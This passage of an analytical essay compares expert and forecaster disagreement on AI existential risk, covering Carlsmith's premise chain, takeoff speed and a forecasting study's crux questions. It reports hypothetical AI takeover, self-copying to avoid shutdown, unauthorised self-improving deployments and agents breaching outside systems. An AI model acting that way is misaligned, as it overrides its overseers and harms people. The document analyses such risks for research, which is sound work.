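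Garfinkel also found it hard to give a probability because he wasn't sure what would count as disempowerment. He asked whether it would include a world run by computer copies of human brains. Carlsmith replied that he tended to count such copies as human. If reviewers imagine different outcomes, some of the gap between their numbers comes from the wording of the premises.

A premise can also explain little of the gap between two people's estimates and still matter a lot to one of them. Timelines account for only 10% of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, but Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. The 10% covers only their disagreement about whether APS systems will arrive by then, and leaves out how the arrival date affects the probabilities Soares assigns to later premises.

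### Where takeoff enters the chain

Carlsmith deliberately left takeoff speed out of his premises. He says people use "take-off" for at least five things: rapid progress, progress much faster than past trends would predict, one group getting far ahead, AI feeding back into AI research, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. He thinks serious risk can arise without any of them, and his argument assumes none. He points out that humans disempowered chimpanzees even though no single person or institution rules the world.

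Takeoff speed would still influence at least three of the premises:

- **Timelines.** If AI speeds up AI research, APS systems will arrive sooner after weaker AI does, which makes them more likely by 2070.
- **High-impact failures.** Faster progress leaves less time to learn from early failures and correct them before they cause a trillion dollars of damage.
- **Disempowerment.** Carlsmith says that slower takeoff in particular makes him doubt that such damage would grow into a complete loss of power.

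These premises make up 58% of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Takeoff could lie behind all of that 58% or none of it.

Adding "takeoff will be fast" as a seventh premise wouldn't solve the problem, because the chain would then exclude every catastrophe that follows a slow takeoff. To include both cases, each person's probability for a premise such as disempowerment has to be an average:

P(disempowerment) = P(fast) × P(disempowerment if fast) + P(slow) × P(disempowerment if slow)

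This is a sum, so logarithms can't divide it into separate shares for takeoff and everything else. Readers also can't work out what went into the average from the published numbers. If both men thought disempowerment was certain after a fast takeoff and impossible after a slow one, Carlsmith's 40% and Soares's 95% would be their probabilities of a fast takeoff, and takeoff would explain their whole disagreement about this premise. But they could report the same numbers if neither thought speed made any difference, in which case takeoff would explain none of the disagreement.

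Carlsmith asked Soares how pessimistic he would be if takeoff were slower, or if it were harder for an AI to gain a decisive advantage. Carlsmith expected this to be an important source of disagreement. According to a partial summary by Bensinger, Soares answered that the difference between narrow and general AI might be a crux, and that general AI would "hit the Earth like a hammer". His answer is closer to a claim about sharp capability generalization than to one about economic takeoff, and the summary gives no probabilities for a slower takeoff.

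Soares's other comments also show that a single premise can contain several claims. He gave two reasons for assigning a high probability to the last part of the argument. He thought few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, perhaps because abilities would rise quickly. He also thought people would waste any warning they got. He called Covid a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

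Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he thought a large enough AI disaster would change people's minds. He imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before governments regained control by shutting down the internet. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but he thought an AI that could do that much harm would probably be able to do more. Their disagreement about disempowerment is therefore partly about sharp capability gains and partly about civilizational adequacy, and the 33% share doesn't separate the two.

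### Does a chain understate the risk?

Soares objected that splitting an argument into steps tends to make its conclusion look unlikely. If someone tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving every step a probability of about 50%, the conclusion gets 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six. He worried that Carlsmith's 5% was mostly a result of this effect, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

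He also argued that disaster can arrive by many routes, while survival may require several things to go right. For example, he suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. These weren't his own estimates, but he used them to show that multiplying a chain of probabilities can make survival look just as unlikely as catastrophe.

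His third point was that if the first few premises turn out to be true, a common cause may make the rest likely too. In that case, people who treat each premise as a fresh source of doubt will set the later probabilities too low.

Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do depend on a chain of events. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of those events. He had also argued, in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that failing to split a claim into premises can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true.

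He accepted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises, for example if alignment was easy but people failed at it anyway. But he doubted that such routes made up most of the risk, since almost any story of an AI takeover includes great damage and a loss of human power. He answered the survival chain in the same way, arguing that survival doesn't strictly need all three conditions because people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

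Carlsmith agreed with much of the point about common causes, and named fast or concentrated takeoff and general civilizational incompetence as possible examples. He thought a good argument should make any such cause its own premise, and hoped to try versions of the argument built around these factors.

Soares's own estimate was lower for the six-premise version of the argument (69%) than for a three-premise version (77%). This eight-point difference is small compared with the 64 points between him and Carlsmith on the same six premises, so the number of steps alone can't explain their disagreement. The longer chain may still have lowered Carlsmith's estimate more than Soares's. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, but this is weak evidence that length didn't affect his estimate, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

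### How much the shares depend on the premises

The three-premise version also provides a check on the shares. It combines incentives with alignment difficulty and puts everything from high-impact failures onwards into one premise. Carlsmith assigned the three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and Soares assigned them 85%, 95% and 95%.

| Part of the argument | Share with three premises | Share with six premises, added up |
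|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 9% | 10% |
| Incentives and alignment difficulty | 35% | 40% |
| Failures, disempowerment and catastrophe | 55% | 50% |

In both versions, timelines matter least and what happens after deployment accounts for about half of the gap. But only the shorter one has a single premise that explains most of the disagreement. Splitting disempowerment into two premises, one about whether people respond well to the damage and another about whether AIs could win anyway, would probably make alignment difficulty the largest contributor, even if nobody had changed their mind.

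The choice of premises also determines which beliefs can receive a share of the disagreement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently. One of its claims is that some AIs will know that they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. A disagreement about this claim would have its own share in that version, but in Carlsmith's it would be hidden inside other premises, as disagreement about takeoff is.

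## The forecasters' adversarial collaboration

Carlsmith's chain can't show how much takeoff speed contributes to a disagreement, because the reviewers didn't say how likely each premise would be in a slow takeoff and in a fast one. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute collected similar conditional estimates by asking 22 people how likely certain developments were, including an economic boom, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if each one happened. It used their answers to work out whether each development would bring the two sides closer together or push them further apart.

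### A second attempt at agreement

The institute had brought AI experts and forecasters together once before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and gave participants an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group did much to change the other's views. Some readers suspected that the forecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, since they had discussed it for only a couple of months alongside many other questions.

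*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that tested this suspicion. It ran in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

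Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, preferably questions that would have a clear answer by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each.

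The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count, so the answers aren't directly comparable with Christiano's estimates of takeover.

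The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began, so some of this convergence would probably have happened without any discussion.

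Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares made the same claim when he objected to Carlsmith's chain of premises. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that people may need longer than eight weeks to understand an opposing view deeply.

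### How to score a crux

The institute scored each question in two ways. The first was value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. *Conditional Trees* also used this measure. A question scores highly if the answer could change the person's forecast a lot and they are unsure what it will be. An alien invasion would change almost anyone's view of the future, but asking whether one will happen has little VOI because nearly everyone expects the answer to be no.

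If C is the possible crux and U is the catastrophe, the following formula reproduces the study's worked example:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q, calculated here with base-10 logarithms. The institute chose a logarithmic scale because it considered a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

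In the example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would put the risk at 28%, and if it doesn't, at 15.7%. D is 0.00797 in the first case and 0.00266 in the second, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045.

This number means little without comparing it to the most Alice could learn. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of about 0.217, so her question is about 2% as informative as the oracle. For a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, even the oracle would have a VOI of only 0.0034, because it would almost certainly confirm what the skeptic already believes. The institute therefore also expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum possible for that forecaster.

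Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. It compares their gap today with the average gap after they learn the answer:

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

The gap between forecasts p and q is D(p, q) + D(q, p). It adds up what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view if the other was right. The weight w combines the two people's probabilities for C by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative.

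The institute's best convergent crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 had one of the two versions of this question as their best convergent crux due by 2030. The median pair was two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

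| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined probability w is about 22%. On the logarithmic scale, the gap falls from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, which Rosenberg and colleagues report as a 5.35% reduction. They convert this to a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives about 21.7, a fall of 4.6%. By either method, the best question they found would reduce the disagreement by only about one percentage point on average.

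Blake and Yael expect to converge because evaluators will probably not find these abilities, in which case Yael would become less worried and Blake's view would hardly change. If evaluators did find them, both would become more worried, and the gap between them would grow by almost eight points.

### What the takeoff questions showed

Four of the questions are directly relevant to takeoff. Two are about economic growth and two about AI speeding up its own development. The table lists the median answers, with the concerned group first and the skeptics second, and includes the METR question for comparison.

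| Question | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Expected reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows by more than 15% in any year by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 19.75% / 0.10% | −5.34% |
| AI writes AI: unasked, an AI writes software better at writing AI software and deploys it without permission, by 2030 | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 20.71% / 0.10% | 1.58% |
| Fast AI efficiency gains: the computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 23.06% / 0.10% | 1.43% |
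| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0.09% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, by 2030 | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.78% / 0.10% | 5.35% |

Each number is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person. This is why, in the METR row, the concerned group's risk can be 25% after a yes and 22.78% after a no, even though its starting median was also 25%.

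The two groups disagreed sharply about whether a boom would happen. Every concerned participant put the chance of 15% growth at 15% or more, and no skeptic put it above 11.2%. The growth question was also the most informative one for the concerned group, with a median score of 8.93% of the maximum, compared with 2.43% for their best question with a 2030 deadline. For the skeptics, the growth question scored 0.02%.

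Yet it was a divergent crux, because participants disagreed about what a boom would mean. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk if it happened, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would be evidence of very powerful AI, and so of danger to come. Others thought people could get that much economic value out of AI only if they had learned to control it.

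A hypothetical pair shows how this moves people's estimates further apart. A skeptic puts the risk near zero and the chance of a boom at 2%. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a boom at 43%. The formula combines their probabilities of a boom into about 11%, so it gives most of the weight to the no-boom outcome. Suppose a boom would reassure the concerned participant and lower her risk estimate to 15%. To be consistent, she has to raise it to about 33% if no boom comes, and the expected gap grows from 25 points to about 31. If a boom would instead raise her estimate to 35%, its absence would lower it to about 17%, and the expected gap would shrink to about 19 points.

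Six of the 11 concerned participants would lower their estimate after a boom, which probably explains why the median pair diverges. The medians in the table give the misleading impression that the group would be slightly more worried.

Participants agreed far more about fast efficiency gains. Nearly all considered a hundredfold gain within a month a bad sign, since it would suggest that AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself. This question was the second-best convergent crux by median VOD, but six others would remove a larger share of the median pair's gap, and it was the best convergent crux for only three of the 121 pairs.

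"AI writes AI" would make every concerned participant who answered it more worried. It was the best convergent crux for seven pairs, and for one pair, Pascal and Ash, it would remove more than a fifth of the disagreement. However, it combines evidence of a faster takeoff (an AI improves AI software) with evidence of misalignment (the AI deploys the result without permission). The unauthorized deployment could alarm even someone who expects a fast takeoff to be quite safe.

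The question about US growth had no value to the median person in either group. Many participants saw little connection between growth and the risk from AI. Others pointed out that 4% wouldn't be very surprising, since the American economy grew that fast in the late 1990s. The result shows only that people wouldn't recognise an economic takeoff from 4% growth, and a takeoff could still matter to the risk.

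People who care about takeoff speed can therefore react quite differently to different measures of it. A sudden jump in AI efficiency would worry both groups, whereas a boom would reassure some people and frighten others, even if they put the overall risk at similar levels.

### Two readings of "if"

The institute asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which participants could read in two ways. On the all-else-equal reading, they imagine changing one thing about the world, such as the rate of growth, and ask what effect it would have. On the all-things-considered reading, they imagine learning that the change has happened and ask what else must be true.

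The two readings can lead to opposite answers. Someone who sees three fire engines outside a house should think serious damage more likely, even though fire engines reduce damage. Similarly, a strict AI law might make the world safer, but news that governments had passed one might mean that AI had done something frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants used the all-things-considered reading, so they say they can't tell whether participants thought an event would itself make the world safer or more dangerous.

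Xander, one of the concerned participants, said that 15% growth would probably mean that people had built superintelligence and survived that year. Xander would then lower their estimate of the risk to perhaps 25%, because such growth would rule out futures in which AI kills everyone before a boom can start, not because growth itself protects anyone.

Suppose someone sees three possible futures. In the first, which she thinks is 10% likely, AI kills everyone while the economy is still growing normally. In the second, at 40%, AI produces a boom and has a 15% chance of killing everyone. In the third, at 50%, AI stays weak and harmless. Her estimate of the risk is 15% if there is a boom and 16.7% if there isn't (10 ÷ 60). Seeing a boom would therefore make her slightly less worried, even though she thinks the most sudden takeoff is by far the deadliest.

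Yudkowsky described the first of these futures in his exchange with Christiano, predicting ordinary growth until an AI suddenly killed everyone. That would be a no on the growth question, while Christiano's slow takeoff would be a yes because it requires growth of about 19% a year. The question therefore separates futures by whether they include an enormous boom, not by takeoff speed, and some of the fastest takeoffs would be a no.

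### Takeoff and the four drivers

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They don't list takeoff speed separately, but it bears on all four to some degree.

They call the first one timelines, though much of it is about takeoff in the sense used here. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the skeptics. But when the institute asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

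The skeptics expected this long wait because the last few per cent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as the last few problems with driverless cars have been. They also thought that robots might lag far behind AI's mental abilities, that AI might run out of useful training data, and that people might choose not to use it widely. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would soon speed up AI research and could act through people and computers without needing robots.

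This is probably the study's strongest evidence that the two groups disagree about takeoff, and it comes from a survey about the long term, not from the growth question. It doesn't show that takeoff is a crux, because the institute didn't ask the skeptics how much risk they would expect if AI took only a few years to go from doing 95% of mental work to displacing humanity. The institute lists why the skeptics expect a longer gap as a subject for further research.

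The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters, including the death of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median chance of at least one of them over the next thousand years was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours highlighted this finding in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The groups differed mostly about when such a disaster would happen. The concerned group put 35% on one before 2100, and the skeptics put 7.6%. For the period between 2200 and 3023, the figures were 1% and 20%.

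The groups were much further apart on whether AI would want to harm people. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. Skeptics argued that an AI could have an enormous range of goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. Concerned participants answered that many goals would give an AI reason to take people's resources or to stop them from interfering. Most of this argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. But one concerned participant, Stella, included a point that does in her list of the skeptics' best arguments: if progress is smooth, no AI will be much cleverer than all the others, and the rest may have reasons to keep existing institutions going.

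Skeptics also emphasised how hard it would be to kill everyone. To see how much this mattered, the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group's was 32%. So the skeptics' doubts that AI could kill everyone explain only part of the disagreement.

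Skeptics expected society to notice dangerous AI behaviour and act on it. One wrote that humans have a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group believed. A concerned participant summarised the skeptics' case as the view that danger would become apparent before it reached critical levels. That argument depends partly on takeoff speed, because people need time between the first clear warning and the point when they can no longer stop AI. Concerned participants worried that competition would push developers to take risks even if they saw the danger.

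### How much the numbers can support

Each group had only 11 people, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that they couldn't reliably rank many of their questions above others once they allowed for chance. The participants also weren't a random sample. The institute chose skeptics who had written good explanations in the tournament and worked well with others, and it found the concerned participants largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

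Participants gave only one of the two conditional forecasts directly. The institute asked for the risk if the answer was yes and calculated the risk if it was no:

P(U if not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

One concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30%. Riley gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates by 2030, and would lower the risk to 15% if they did. The calculated risk if they don't is (30% − 20% × 15%) ÷ 80%, or about 34%. Careless estimates of the first three numbers make the fourth unreliable. For example, someone who put the risk at 20%, the chance of a crux happening at 75% and the risk if it happened at 30% would get a negative probability, since 75% of 30% is more than 20%. The institute dropped thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

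Some forecasts also changed when people had longer to think. One question asked whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the answer were yes was 37% in the quick version, well above their starting estimate, and 17% in the longer version, well below it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also may not change their minds as they predict. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered those estimates during the project because of how governments and the public responded to AI.

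The low scores don't prove that cruxes are unimportant. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect it to change much. She can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, because a higher chance would put her current estimate above 0.1%. The answer to a question due by 2030 may also reveal little about the following 70 years. And because the institute looked at the questions one at a time, it can't say how much people would change their estimates if several surprising things happened together.

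It is hard to know which group's forecasts deserve more trust. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took the skeptics' refusal to revise their forecasts as a strong sign that the case for AI risk isn't good enough, because they were clever people with good records and little to lose by changing their minds. But most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about geopolitics over no more than two years, and that skill may not carry over to predictions about the year 2100.

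The study's biggest limitation for the dispute between pessimists and moderates is that it compared a concerned group with skeptics. The concerned group's estimates ranged from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end, and most of its members were probably closer to Christiano in 2022 than to Yudkowsky. A question that failed to narrow the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics could therefore still divide pessimists from moderates.

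The closest evidence on that second dispute is the split within the concerned group, where six members would be less worried after a boom and five would be more worried. If pessimists and moderates are divided in the same way, persuading both that a boom is coming could push their risk estimates further apart. We can't tell from the split alone whether the members who are already more worried are the ones who fear a boom. Readers could check, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public package of data and code, includes each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. But with only 11 people, any pattern could easily be due to chance.

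The group also split over the METR question. Xander would add ten percentage points because a yes would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Zoe would be a little less worried because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem. Riley thought a yes would both shorten timelines and make a good policy response more likely, and didn't know how the two would balance out. So even concerned people who agree that AI is advancing faster can differ on the risk, because they expect society to use the warning differently.

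### The 2030 questions so far

In *Conditional Trees*, the institute continued its search for informative questions. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the collaboration study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

An unofficial guide, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred. If this is right, it is a reason to doubt the skeptics' sense of how fast AI advances, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will want to kill people or be able to.

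Most of the collaboration's questions have a 2030 deadline, but events have already affected some of them. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the median skeptic gave 10%. By the end of November 2026, federal law still did not require it. Neither group's median member thought the answer would change the risk.

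The question about alignment researchers resolves yes if at least three of five people (Christiano, Soares, Shah, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo) say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved. Christiano's estimate of near-term risk has risen. Unless that changes, a yes would require three of the other four to become much less worried. This was the most strongly divergent crux in the study, because a no would make concerned participants more worried, while most skeptics would ignore it.

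The METR question is harder to judge. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can break into outside computer systems without permission, which makes a yes look more likely than the skeptics' median forecast of 1%. But for the question to resolve yes, an evaluator has to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory, which takes more than hacking a website. One skeptic, James, pointed out that an AI might only barely have all three abilities, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

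## Why beliefs about takeoff come in bundles

The forecasting study tested its cruxes one at a time, but people's views on them tend to be correlated. A researcher who expects a fast takeoff is often also pessimistic about the outcome, and may prefer different research from a colleague who expects a slow takeoff. This makes it hard to tell which belief causes them to disagree.

### Two camps of alignment researchers

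The reviewer who sorted Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky into three kinds also sorted alignment researchers into two camps. "Prosers" tend to expect a slow takeoff, are more optimistic, and like to reproduce problems in the laboratory and improve their designs by trial and error. Their name comes from "prosaic alignment", which tries to make AI safe without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. "Poets" tend to expect a fast takeoff, are more pessimistic, and want to solve problems on paper before they appear in any existing AI. The reviewer counts Christiano and most safety researchers in industry as prosers, and Yudkowsky and most of his institute as poets.

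This is one participant's impression, and the reviewer, who leans towards the Poets, says few people are purists. The bundle also includes beliefs about the economy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that AI's abilities and its economic effects will advance closely together, while people who expect a rapid one argue that the two could diverge.

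A reader commenting on Christiano's list tied several of these beliefs to timelines. Christiano had put the chance of a singularity, when AI transforms the world beyond recognition, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The reader thought that if Christiano raised the 2030 figure to 50%, most of his 27 disagreements would still hold, but he should expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less effective international coordination, fewer useful warnings and a much higher risk.

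To explain why, the reader described the future that Christiano seemed to expect. In 2035 people still control vast numbers of cheap, clever AIs, which lack a few of the skills they would need to threaten humanity. Minor disasters have alarmed governments, which have probably signed treaties, and alignment researchers have had 13 more years to work. The reader gave that world better than even odds. If AI arrives much sooner, most of these advantages disappear at once. A change in someone's timelines could therefore change their beliefs about takeoff, government and risk together, even if none of those beliefs caused the others.

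### What surveys have found

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for bundles of beliefs in a larger group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers.

People who agreed with one of these three statements tended to agree with the others: future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who agreed with these also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who believed that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to believe that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews,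 "AI as controllable tool" or "AI as uncontrollable agent".

The survey can't show how views on takeoff speed relate to these other beliefs, because none of its nine statements is about speed. The closest are that AGI is too far away to worry about, which 42% accepted, and that existing methods can produce it, which 27% accepted. The correlations also don't prove that there are two separate camps, since they would look much the same if opinion varied gradually from one extreme to the other. And some beliefs aren't part of the bundle, such as whether AIs might deserve moral concern, which had little to do with people's other answers.

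A later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), examined takeoff more directly through interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw steady improvement of present methods as a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants also said their colleagues tended to think as they did. The sample was small and far from random, since 182 people received invitations and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

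### Three explanations

Beliefs could come in bundles for at least three reasons, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens if someone changes their mind only about takeoff | What best predicts all of someone's views |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about takeoff cause the others | Their other views follow | What they think about takeoff |
| A deeper view causes them all | Their other views mostly stay the same | The deeper view, wherever they work |
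| People adopt their group's package | Their other views stay the same unless the group changes too | Which group they belong to |

Beliefs about takeoff speed can shape other beliefs about AI risk, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice problems and fix them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found an example of this reasoning in public debate. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into chains of premises, then compared chains that led to opposite conclusions. One comparison was between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently.

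The two men disagreed on seven points, including whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. According to the models, settling that question would also have settled four of the others. The men would still have disagreed about whether many well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether people can count on finding countermeasures, as they have for past technologies.

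This is fairly good evidence that people use beliefs about speed to argue for their other beliefs. But people don't always hold a view for the reasons they give, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The question about gradual arrival is also partly about safety research, because "gradually enough" depends on how fast that research moves.

It would be more convincing if people changed their minds about takeoff and then about everything else. Shlegeris's history fits this pattern, since he gave up an argument for near-certain doom as his views on takeoff changed. Christiano's is harder to interpret because several of his beliefs changed at once. He now expects AI sooner and gives a higher near-term risk, much as the reader of his list predicted. But anyone who expects AI sooner will assign more of the risk to the next few years, even if their estimate of the total risk hasn't changed.

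People may disagree about takeoff because they disagree about what intelligence is. If intelligence rests on a few insights, finding the last one could make AI far more capable very quickly. Experiments on today's systems might then teach researchers little about later ones, which would make theory more valuable. If intelligence has many parts that developers improve one at a time, takeoff should be slower and experiments more useful. Someone could therefore base the whole bundle of beliefs on their view of intelligence, without basing the others on their view of takeoff.

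Christiano modelled progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is AI's level of ability. Growth in this model accelerates smoothly and becomes infinite on a definite date. The reviewer suggests that AI designed specifically to improve itself might follow a second curve of the same type, which starts lower but eventually overtakes the first. Suppose that when the curves cross, the first is five years from becoming infinite, and the second grows ten times as fast from the same level. The remaining time then falls from five years to six months, even though AI's ability doesn't jump.

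The same view also makes the reviewer more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Today's AI seems to lack several human abilities, and finding them could take a long time. The reviewer therefore expects a later arrival than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does, and gives this as one reason for the optimism. A single deep belief can thus point to both a faster takeoff and a lower risk, so it won't always produce the usual bundle.

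After comparing the main arguments on each side, Koçak and colleagues suggest a different deep question. Optimists tend to treat AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists treat it as a process whose abilities and failures can surprise the people running it. The pessimists' view makes sudden gains, failed safety training and poor human oversight all seem more likely.

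People also differ in how far they trust theory. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that critics often dismiss the danger of an AI takeover as speculative, while people who study where AI is heading may have to speculate. It says this difference in method probably causes some of the disagreement over whether to prioritize preventing a takeover.

Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar in the forecasting study. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans spread. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to find of little use in forecasting.

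The median concerned participant and the median skeptic both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 researchers would have a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. If researchers did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. But the concerned side would choose the experts who judged whether the solution counted, so some skeptics may have kept their estimates the same because they distrusted the judges rather than the theory.

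People may also pick up several opinions at once from people they trust. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, among questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative one for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic would not move. Skeptics would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds, but concerned participants would learn much less from that than from alignment researchers changing theirs.

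Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds only for a good reason, such as surprising new evidence, than that participants follow the crowd. If people trust those who reason as they do, then people who share a deeper view would also see their peers as the best source of information, so the finding fits both explanations.

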